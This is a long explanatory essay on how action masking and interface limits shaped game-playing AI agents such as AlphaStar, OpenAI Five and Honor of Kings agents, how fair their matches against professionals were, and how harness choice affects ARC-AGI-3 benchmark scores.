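Naive masking scored as well as correct masking on two of the maps, nearly as well on the largest, and much better on the smallest, where the agent learned to cross the map and harvest the resources on the far side. But its training was unstable. Each update changed the policy much more than under any other method, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which AlphaStar also used to penalize departures from human play. Learning also slowed sharply as the maps grew. On the largest, naive masking took 49% of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18% for correct masking. Huang and Ontañón expect naive masking to do worse on harder tasks, which is plausible,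 but their experiments did not test this.

The results come from four runs per setting on one simple task with no active opponent. The difference between masks and penalties on the larger maps is too big to be due to chance, but the experiments don't measure how much time a mask saves in a full game.

### What a mask saved in Honor of Kings

Tencent measured this in the one-against-one mode of Honor of Kings. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that chooses the parts of an action independently, such as which button to press and in which direction to aim. This keeps the network simple, but it lets the agent combine parts that do not fit together. The researchers added a mask to restore the missing connections. It removes four kinds of choice:

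- moving in a direction that an obstacle blocks;
- using a skill or attack that is not ready;
- acting while an enemy's skill or item prevents it;
- anything that the particular hero or its items do not allow.

They then trained versions of the agent for one hero, the marksman DiRenJie, with different components added to a basic version.

| Version | Games won against the basic version | Training time until improvement stopped |
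|---|---|---|
| Basic | – | 80 hours |
| Basic + mask | 50.5% | 65 hours |
| Basic + attention over possible targets | 75% | 90 hours |
| Basic + memory (a recurrent network) | 73% | 100 hours |
| All three | 90% | 80 hours |

The mask cut training time by 19%, or 15 hours, without changing the agent's strength. The other two components made the agent stronger but slower to train. The time saved is considerable because Tencent used 48 GPUs and 18,000 CPU cores for each hero.

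Masking helped much less in Honor of Kings than in μRTS, where agents solved the task with masks and failed without them. The basic Honor of Kings agent had far more experience, since Tencent's system generated the equivalent of about 500 years of human play per hero per day. It also had fewer possible mistakes to make, because it controlled a single hero with a short list of buttons. Given enough games, an agent with so few options can apparently learn the rules by itself. However, Ye and colleagues tested only one hero and did not remove the mask from the complete agent.

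Tencent kept action masking when it moved to full five-on-five matches. In *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the agent chooses what to do, then whom to target, then how to do it, and uses a similar mask to avoid unnecessary exploration.

### Rules and opinions

A mask that blocks exactly the illegal actions can't deprive an agent of a winning strategy. If illegal commands have no effect in the game, an agent with a mask can match any play of an agent without one by choosing to do nothing whenever the other would issue an illegal command. This holds as long as the mask always leaves "do nothing" available, and OpenAI Five's list of actions always included it.

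It can be hard to tell whether a mask follows the game's rules exactly. For example, one of OpenAI's filters checks for a valid target nearby, but a human player can order a hero to attack a distant enemy, and the hero will walk into range first. If the filter removes such orders, it is stricter than the game, though the agent would lose little because it could move closer and then attack. Tencent's mask draws on what Ye and colleagues call the prior knowledge of experienced players, yet all four of its categories appear to describe things that the game prevents.

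OpenAI's filters were also looser than the rules in one respect. They covered primary actions but not every choice of target, so OpenAI Five could still aim a spell at a unit that the spell could not affect. The game treated this as no action, and the agent had to learn to avoid it. (During training, OpenAI did exclude the parameters that the chosen action ignores from the update, because they had no influence on what happened and their gradients would have been pure noise.)

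Developers can also remove legal commands that they consider useless. *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kanervisto, Scheller and Hautamäki, 2020) gives examples from Minecraft competitions for trained agents. Many entrants removed the command to sneak, which is rarely needed to make progress, and the command to walk backwards, which makes an untrained agent jitter on the spot. Some kept the attack button permanently pressed, because agents that always attack learn sooner to gather resources. In a Doom competition, the winner of one track used an agent with only six actions, although the game offered 38 buttons and five continuous controls.

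These choices reflect assumptions about good play that can be wrong. An agent that can't walk backwards can never retreat while facing its enemy, even when that would be useful. OpenAI Five's scripts for purchases and couriers limited the agent in the same way, and Berner and colleagues believed that it could eventually have played better without them. The ready-made commands that DSGBench offers to language models build in far more of these assumptions.

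AlphaStar's penalty for departing from human play was a softer version of masking, because an agent could still adopt an unusual command if it won enough games. Under a hard mask, the agent never tries the command, so it can't learn that the command is useful.

### How much shaping helps

Kanervisto and colleagues use the term action-space shaping for any change to a game's commands that is meant to make learning easier. Besides removing actions, developers often replace a continuous control, such as mouse movement, with a few fixed steps, or merge simultaneous button presses into one list of combinations. The researchers tested these changes in several games and found that the effects varied widely.

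Their StarCraft II experiments are the closest to AlphaStar's problem. They used four of the short training games that DeepMind released with its tools, and compared agents with the full list of commands, agents with a mask over unavailable commands, and agents with a mask and a minimal list of only the commands needed for the best possible play.

| Training game | Effect of the mask | Further effect of the minimal list |
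|---|---|---|
| Build as many marines as possible | Crucial for learning | Much better final result |
| Collect minerals and gas | Significant improvement | Much faster learning |
| Collect scattered mineral shards with two marines | None | None |
| Defeat a group of roaches (armoured Zerg units) with marines | None | None |

Kanervisto and colleagues do not explain the split, but it may arise because a mask helps most when the available actions change during the game. In the last two games, the agent starts with all the soldiers it needs and mostly has to move and attack, which it can do at any time. In the first two, it must construct buildings and train units in a certain order, so what it can do depends on what it has already built. The full game of StarCraft II, with hundreds of command types and long chains of prerequisites, is much more like the first two.

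The minimal lists helped because the researchers knew which commands the best play required. Those commands are easy to identify for a game about building marines but probably impossible for a full match, where players still invent strategies after years of practice.

In Doom, agents did better with more buttons on the harder tasks, which were gathering medical kits in a maze and fighting randomly appearing enemies. Agents that could only move forward, turn left and attack did worse, although they strictly needed nothing else. By contrast, in Obstacle Tower, a game about climbing through randomly generated levels, every version of the agent that could walk backwards learned more slowly. In six Atari games, removing unused buttons made no clear difference on average. In one of them, Enduro, agents with all the buttons beat agents with only the necessary ones, although the extra buttons gave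 them no new abilities.

Kanervisto and colleagues advise developers to start with only the necessary actions and restore the others once the agent can learn. OpenAI took much the same approach with Dota 2 and ran into its weakness. An agent that has learned to win without an action may never learn what that action is for.

All these agents trained briefly compared with OpenAI Five or AlphaStar, and in StarCraft II they learned only simple behaviour that was far from optimal. Shaping might matter less with thousands of times more experience, as Tencent's result suggests. More training would not reduce the harm from removing a strategy in the same way, because an agent cannot learn to use a command it does not have.

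### Legal play and humanlike play

Masking illegal moves means an agent doesn't have to learn which moves are legal, but it does not make the agent play more like a person. People learn the legal moves from the rules and a few failed attempts, and a good player knows them by the time of a match.

If anything, a mask makes the agent play slightly less like a human. People press a spell's key a moment too early or order a unit they can't yet afford, and each mistake wastes a little time. An agent with a complete mask never makes these mistakes. The advantage is probably minor. OpenAI Five's observations already included how long each spell needed to recharge and whether the hero could cast it, so its filters added no information about the hero's own spells.

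A careless mask could give an agent hidden information. If a program computed the available targets from the full game state, an attack command might become available when an invisible enemy came into range, and the agent could learn to react to the change. OpenAI's interface to Dota 2 offered some protection, because code that used it could not query anything in the fog of war.

The limits that imitate human players are separate from the masks. Tencent's one-on-one agent chose an action every 133 milliseconds, which Ye and colleagues compare to the response time of top amateurs. AlphaStar's cap of 22 actions in five seconds applied to legal commands.

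Masking could also enforce a human limit if developers blocked the right commands. AlphaStar, for example, could target a particular unit only inside its camera window, and setting the probability of targeting any unit outside the window to zero would be a simple way to impose such a rule. But developers would have to decide which commands a person could not give, because the game's rules allow nearly all of AlphaStar's superhuman options. Selecting five wounded stalkers from opposite ends of the map in a single action is legal, so a mask of illegal moves would not remove it.

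## How the restrictions affected judgments of the agents

DeepMind and OpenAI each claimed a first in 2019, and each worded its claim to fit its agent's restrictions. Vinyals and colleagues call AlphaStar the first agent to reach the highest league of a widespread professional esport "without simplification of the game". Berner and colleagues call OpenAI Five the first AI system to defeat the world champions at an esport.

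OpenAI Five beat champions at a reduced version of Dota 2. AlphaStar played the complete version of StarCraft II, but its rating came from games against opponents assigned by the ladder, and DeepMind never published a match against a reigning champion.

| Claim | Opponents | The game | Limits on the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, January 2019: matches "without any game restrictions" | Two professionals, ten games | Standard rules, one race, one map | 50 actions in 5 seconds; view of the whole map |
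| OpenAI, April 2019: first AI to beat esports world champions | OG, two games | 17 of 117 heroes, four items left out | Average reaction time of 217 ms; no camera; scripted purchases and courier |
| DeepMind, October 2019: top league "without simplification" | Ladder players, 90 games | Standard rules, three races, four maps | 22 non-duplicate actions in 5 seconds; camera window |

### What each claim depends on

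The restricted hero pool matters most to OpenAI's claim, because it let the program look up the value of every possible draft and kept OG from using its knowledge of the other 100 heroes. The scripts matter less, because OpenAI believed the agent would have played better without them.

Berner and colleagues also hypothesize that their methods can solve any continuous, zero-sum game between two teams that developers can simulate in hundreds of thousands of copies at once. Early training runs with 80 heroes make this plausible, but OpenAI stopped before solving Dota 2 with all 117 heroes, so it had not confirmed the hypothesis even for the game it was studying.

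DeepMind's October claim involved only a small reduction of the game. Blizzard changed the set of seven ladder maps a few weeks before the test, and the team ran AlphaStar on the four maps that remained from the old set instead of retraining it. The reduction was small because human players can also limit themselves to four maps.

The October claim depends on the human limits. Vinyals and colleagues begin their paper by faulting earlier StarCraft agents for simplifying the game, using superhuman abilities or relying on hand-written parts. AlphaStar played standard StarCraft with a learned policy. It is less clear that it lacked superhuman abilities, because it could still select any set of its units anywhere on the map.

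In January, DeepMind (2019) described the December 2018 matches as free of "any game restrictions", although the agents saw the whole map and could play only one matchup. In October, DeepMind used the same words for the ladder games. The phrase is accurate if it means that DeepMind hadn't altered the rules of StarCraft, but a reader could easily have taken it to cover the agents' interface too, which would have been wrong for the December matches.

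Vinyals and colleagues also compare the two systems. They correctly note that OpenAI Five, unlike AlphaStar, played by simplified rules with a subset of heroes, used hard-coded parts and had no camera limit. Berner and colleagues add that OpenAI wrote scripts for buying items, while DeepMind handled a similar problem, the order in which to construct buildings, by using statistics from human games to guide AlphaStar's training. Both teams therefore used human knowledge for long-term purchasing decisions. AlphaStar was still freer, because it chose its own strategy in its ladder games.

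The word "Grandmaster" can also mislead, because Blizzard reserves this league for the top 200 players in each region and many professionals rank well above the lower end of it. TLO's rating was 6,334. Under DeepMind's rating model, the final Protoss agent, rated 6,275, would have beaten him in about 46% of games, the Terran agent in 31% and the Zerg agent in 19%. An earlier version had beaten him 5–0, but he was playing his second race and the agent had looser limits. Scientific American described the October result well when it wrote that AlphaStar beat "all but the very best humans".

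### Serral at BlizzCon

In November 2019 Blizzard let visitors to BlizzCon, its fan convention in California, play against AlphaStar, as Digital Trends' *BlizzCon 2019 attendees tried to beat Google's DeepMind A.I. in StarCraft II* (2019) reported. Serral, one of the very best players, played it there, though under poor conditions.

The result comes from a thread on the StarCraft forum TL.net, where franzji (2019) and others discussed the convention. One poster, linking to messages by TLO, reported that AlphaStar had won 4–1 with both sides playing Zerg. Another replied that Serral could not use his own equipment or set up his hotkeys. A third thought the games involved Protoss.

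Professionals rely on years of habit to find the right hotkey without looking, so playing without their hotkeys handicaps them, in addition to whatever limits the agent had. The 4–1 score is still some evidence that AlphaStar could beat a top player in a casual setting, but it can't establish that AlphaStar was better than Serral. DeepMind's published claims don't rely on it.

### Who approved AlphaStar's limits

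Vinyals and colleagues twice describe AlphaStar's conditions as approved by a professional player. DeepMind's announcement called them "professionally approved conditions". The paper also thanks MaNa and another professional, Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, for their advice, but the approval consists of a short statement by TLO.

TLO praised AlphaStar's control and wrote that the new version felt very different from the one in the January broadcast. He found it better than humans in some respects and worse in others, and he considered some differences unavoidable. Overall, it felt "very fair" to him.

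He was well placed to judge because he was one of the few professionals who had played both the unrestricted and restricted versions. But he was also judging his own work, since he had advised DeepMind on how to avoid unfair advantages and is an author of the paper. This doesn't suggest that he was insincere, but a professional with no part in the project who played a series against the agent under the published limits would have been a better witness.

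The ladder test gave DeepMind a separate reason to set strict limits. Before the results appeared, Korzekwa pointed out that DeepMind did not want its opponents to know they were facing a program, and that inhuman speed would have exposed it. This is a good argument for limiting speed, which people notice, but a weaker one for stopping the agent from selecting units without control groups, which players recognised only when they watched the replays.

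Interviewees sometimes described the restrictions as stricter than they were. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*, Vinyals said that AlphaStar could not act outside its camera view, although according to his paper it could send units anywhere on the map. He began to say that the agent might see some things more precisely than a person, then corrected himself to "different". TLO gave the example of a fight between 32 units and 31, in which the agent might work out that it had the advantage, though he thought such cases were rare and that people are good at sensing these things. He had also seen AlphaStar blow up its own units.

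### What observers objected to

Korzekwa's early 2019 survey collected impressions of the first matches from interested outsiders. He received 22 replies and discarded two because the respondents failed an attention check. Five respondents had some connection to AI Impacts.

Respondents rated 12 possible influences on the matches against MaNa. Peak APM and the whole-map view ranked highest, and the choice of map and of professional ranked lowest. Every respondent considered AlphaStar's micro an important factor. Most thought the matches were unfair in AlphaStar's favor, and some did not consider it equal to the best humans even though it had just won ten straight games against professionals. Weighting the answers by the respondents' knowledge of StarCraft or AI barely changed them.

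Of the 20 respondents, eight had expected an agent of this strength at about that time, seven had expected one later, one had expected one earlier, and four had no expectation. As a group, they were not hard to impress or unusually surprised, and their doubts were about what the victory meant. The survey shows that some people who follow AI had such doubts, but it can't show how common the doubts were because the sample was small and most respondents knew Korzekwa.

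Press criticism of AlphaStar focused mostly on how DeepMind described it. Young (2019), in *AI Hasn't Really Mastered StarCraft II*, called the agent remarkable and accepted the match conditions, even though they favored it, but objected to claims implying that it played under human-like restrictions. Rock Paper Shotgun, reporting on the January broadcast, credited DeepMind with using the same StarCraft that anyone can install, while OpenAI used a cut-down Dota 2. It added that AlphaStar lost as soon as DeepMind removed one of its superhuman advantages.

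OpenAI Five drew stronger criticism. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) collected much of it in a study of how researchers and journalists present matches between people and machines. A writer at Motherboard called the agent's interface "basically cheating" and compared OpenAI Five to a team of players with telepathy and mice programmed to carry out several commands with one click. Tournaments had disqualified people for using such mice.

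In August 2018, the AI researcher Mike Cook wrote that he liked the project but noticed the same advantages in play. With a reaction time of 200 milliseconds, which in theory is close to a person's, the agent interrupted spells and combined powerful abilities in ways that seemed impossible for humans. He also warned that it might fail in situations it had never met in self-play, and that its skill in team fights could make it look more competent overall than it was. In April 2019, one public team won ten games in a row by avoiding team fights, which fits his warning.

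OpenAI answered critics by playing down the differences between what the agent and people saw. Haomiao Huang, in an essay that Canaan and colleagues discuss, instead accepted that AlphaStar's control was superhuman and called this a good thing. He argued that DeepMind does research to solve real problems, and that these problems need agents that find and use their own advantages.

Huang's reply is reasonable if the question is what the learning method can do. Someone who wants a program to run a power station would have little reason to limit it to human reaction times. But the reply does not support DeepMind's January argument that AlphaStar won through better decisions, because a win that came from exploiting a mechanical advantage is evidence against it.

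### Is speed part of the skill?

Korzekwa puts the critics' reasoning simply. Computers are already faster than people at the things they can do, so another example of a fast computer teaches us little. He wants to know when AI will make better decisions than people, and winning through speed or by tracking more things at once doesn't answer that question.

A former semi-professional StarCraft player, once ranked Grandmaster, disagreed in a LessWrong discussion of Korzekwa's article. He argued that being good at StarCraft means working out very quickly which actions the situation needs. A weak player takes seconds to find the next move, while a professional finds it in milliseconds because years of practice have made the right responses instinctive.

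In his view, human players are limited by how fast they think, not by how fast their hands move. MaNa's fastest moments, when he flicked between two hotkeys, were faster than anything AlphaStar did, so his hands could have kept up in battle if he had thought of the commands fast enough. A program with a mouse, a keyboard and human motor control would therefore make mostly the same "inhuman" moves. He compared the matches to speed chess against a strong engine, where people lose because the engine calculates faster, not because it moves the pieces faster. He added that anyone who wanted to test long-term planning should have picked another game.

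Korzekwa's evidence about whether players' hands limit them is weaker than it looks. Picking one wounded stalker out of a crowd requires aim, unlike switching between two hotkeys. The professionals in his sample were much slower in combat than outside it, which could be due to slower thinking or to the time it takes to point at small, moving targets. The makers of the Automaton script knew exactly which zerglings to move and still failed badly by hand, although their script ran at a far higher rate than AlphaStar. A direct test would let a professional name targets while software did the clicking. If the player then fought like AlphaStar, that would suggest that hands had been the limit.

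People accept a win at speed chess as real chess, but they keep separate ratings for fast and slow games because strength at one is an imperfect guide to strength at the other. Similarly, being very good at fast StarCraft battles might be a real skill that reveals little about an agent's ability to plan.

Both sides assume that one can separate mechanics from strategy, at least in principle. Suppose that W(m, s) is the chance that a player with mechanics m and strategy s beats a given opponent. The best strategy for that player is

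s*(m) = the strategy s that makes W(m, s) largest

In StarCraft, the best strategy s*(m) depends on the player's mechanics m, so an agent's strategy can't be judged separately from its speed. Building stalkers against MaNa's immortals is a mistake for a human, but AlphaStar won the fight because it could control each stalker separately, so stalkers may have been the right choice given its mechanics.

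AlphaStar's decisions suited what it could do, so the critics are mistaken if they mean that it won despite making poor decisions. But this doesn't establish that it would choose well with human mechanics, since a different strategy is best there and AlphaStar would have had to learn it. The semi-professional's point that fast play involves real judgment is compatible with this.

As with the aim of the Capture the Flag agents, handicapping an agent after training does not show how well the method can find strategies at human speed. The agent keeps playing the strategy that was best under its old limits, which is wrong under the new ones. It has to train under the new limits, and DeepMind trained AlphaStar under the tighter limits of 2019. Vinyals told Rock Paper Shotgun that he wanted the agent to recognise when it could not control a group of units perfectly, move it to safety and come back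 later. An agent with unlimited attention never has to make that decision.

Other participants in the LessWrong discussion pointed to failures of planning. When MaNa used a flying transport to harass the January prototype, the agent chased it with three oracles, which can't shoot at flying units, instead of building a single phoenix, which can. They said the ladder agents scouted little and seldom changed their plans mid-game.

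These failures may have happened because the agents couldn't plan, or because their control was so good that training gave them no reason to learn to plan. The final version of AlphaStar somewhat favors the first explanation, since it still had no answer to invisible lurkers after DeepMind had taken away much of its speed and its full view of the map. But that version also reached Grandmaster, so either it planned better than such episodes suggest or planning matters less in StarCraft than people assumed. Korzekwa's article similarly concludes that either AI can plan and balance priorities, or some tasks that seem to require these abilities do not, at least not at a high level.

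### Seven kinds of fairness

Canaan and colleagues approach the dispute through a common view in sport, that a contest is unfair if circumstances that should not affect the game substantially favor one side. Strength should affect weightlifting but not chess. Speed is plainly part of StarCraft, so a fair match can't require removing it. The paper cites Peter Stone and colleagues, who proposed rules for football between robots and people that would preserve "the essence of the game". A robot should not run much faster than a person, for example, or people would say it had won at something other than football.

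Canaan and colleagues then list seven ways a match between a person and a machine can be unequal, treating each as a matter of degree. The table applies their list to the final AlphaStar and to the version of OpenAI Five that played OG.

| Kind of fairness | Question | AlphaStar, October 2019 | OpenAI Five, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Do both sides get the same information in the same form? | Numbers; full detail on enemy units only inside the camera window | Numbers; everything visible to the team at every step |
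| Output | Do both have the same actions, speed and precision? | Capped action rate; free selection of units | Reaction time near a person's; no mouse to aim |
| Experience | Have both played for as long, under the same conditions? | About 200 years of play, by Vinyals's estimate | About 45,000 years, all in versions of the reduced game |
| Knowledge | Do both have the same compiled knowledge? | 971,000 human games | Item lists based on human habits; a table of all drafts |
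| Compute | Do both have the same computing power? | One consumer graphics card in play, thousands of processor cores in training | Up to 1,536 graphics processors for training updates alone |
| Psychological | Do fear, fatigue and mood affect both? | Humans only | Humans only |
| Common sense | Do both know relevant things about the world? | Humans only | Humans only |

DeepMind and OpenAI restricted their agents almost entirely in input and output, the first two rows of the table. Canaan and colleagues observe that competitions between people also regulate these, through weight classes or drug bans, and treat the other differences as part of a player's ability. People praise a player for knowing more openings or staying calm, but may call the same advantage unfair in a machine.

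AlphaStar's input conditions were clearly fairer than OpenAI Five's. Their output conditions are harder to rank, because AlphaStar had a limit on its rate of action and OpenAI Five had one on its reactions, and neither had to aim a mouse. OpenAI Five had much more experience than its human opponents, but they had an advantage in having played many heroes and items it had never encountered.

Compute attracted less attention than speed, though Rock Paper Shotgun's reporter and Mike Cook both thought that AlphaStar's importance depended on how much of it came from money and how much from ingenuity. David Silver replied that a university could probably reproduce the results if it used its resources well. This sounds optimistic given the training setup. Each of the 12 agents in the league used 256 cores of Google's TPU chips, half to play and half to learn, so the whole league used 3,072 for 44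 days. It also needed the equivalent of about 50,000 ordinary processor cores to run the games.

Canaan and colleagues conclude that no match can be completely fair unless the machine is essentially a person, with a body and a human history, so success at any one game cannot establish human-level intelligence. They still see some value in such matches. They also reject the demand that agents must first learn to see the screen. An agent that plays from pixels can still measure distances more exactly than a person, while a person recognises at a glance that coins are for collecting and fire is for avoiding. If researchers had to solve vision before they could study strategy, work on games would stop, and critics might next demand that agents use a robot arm to type on a real keyboard.

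Their conclusion is convincing for claims about general intelligence, but DeepMind and OpenAI made narrower claims in their papers. A claim about Grandmaster rank requires comparable conditions only where they affect winning at StarCraft. For such claims, the list is more useful than the conclusion because readers can use it to see which conditions to look up.

### Conditions that later accounts got wrong

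AlphaStar and OpenAI Five both learned from processed data, but *AI and Wargaming* (2020), a survey of game AI for military planners, describes AlphaStar as learning from pixels and only OpenAI Five as learning from processed data about units. The error affected the survey's advice, because this supposed difference was part of its reason for recommending OpenAI's kind of setup as probably more relevant for wargames.

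*A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* places OpenAI Five's victory over OG at the 2018 International, the main Dota 2 championship. OpenAI Five beat OG eight months later, at a separate event.

A reader of TL.net's report on the January broadcast proposed replacing the 10–1 in the report's title with two scores, 10–0 for the agents with the raw interface and 0–1 for the one with the camera.

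### Stating the conditions first

Elon Musk gave the conditions for his League of Legends challenge before anyone had agreed to play. Sheep Esports' *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team* (2025) reports that Grok 5 would watch through a camera, learn the game by reading and experimenting, and react and click no faster than an average human. The International Business Times gives the limit as a professional's speed, which is much less strict, and the difference would matter in a match against T1.

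Musk's terms cover speed and direct access to game data, the main complaints about AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, but not precision. They also don't specify whether the click rate is an average over a game or a limit on short bursts, which AlphaStar's first cap didn't restrict enough.

T1 accepted at once, and a co-founder of Riot Games, which makes League of Legends, replied that he was open to discussing it (Sheep Esports, 2025). In December 2025 T1's star player, Lee "Faker" Sang-hyeok, said that chess might have fallen to AI but that he believed his team could win (Outlook Respawn, 2025). Financial News' *Faker, Let's Compete* (2025) gave the first quarter of 2026 as the expected release date for Grok 5. In August 2026 Musk's company was still releasing versions of Grok 4 (9to5Mac, *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6*). As of early October 2026, there was no sign that the match had taken place.

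The question of interfaces now arises in a new form with benchmarks for language models. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. To play, a language model needs a harness, which is software that passes it each state of the game, records what has happened and sends back its moves.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses and published both results on the same day in September 2026, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for models from every company, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own context-management features.

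A long game produces more text than a model can read at once, so context-management software has to keep, shorten or drop old observations. A model that loses track of a rule it discovered fifty moves ago may have to discover it again. The 37-point gap between the two scores therefore reflects the software around the model, not a better model. The Next Web made the same point in the title of its report, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

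The foundation treats Astra's 62.7% as the figure for comparing models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2% in July, so Astra leads by about 33 points on that measure. Comparing 99.9% with 30.2% would more than double the lead, partly because one model had better support. The 99.9% score is the better measure of what OpenAI's complete system can do. OpenAI wrote in *GPT-6 Astra* that its model "saturates" the benchmark, which is true only with the adapter. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra is artificial general intelligence.

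Canaan and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem when they discussed aids such as notes and spare chessboards. They considered the philosophical view that a mind can extend into the tools it uses, so that it matters little whether a resource is inside or outside the player. They noted that, taken to its extreme, this view would let a person "play" a computer by copying another computer's moves. The two harnesses put the boundary of the player in different places, and neither is obviously wrong. Because the foundation published both scores with their conditions, readers can choose between them, as they could not with the single chart of APM averages in January 2019.
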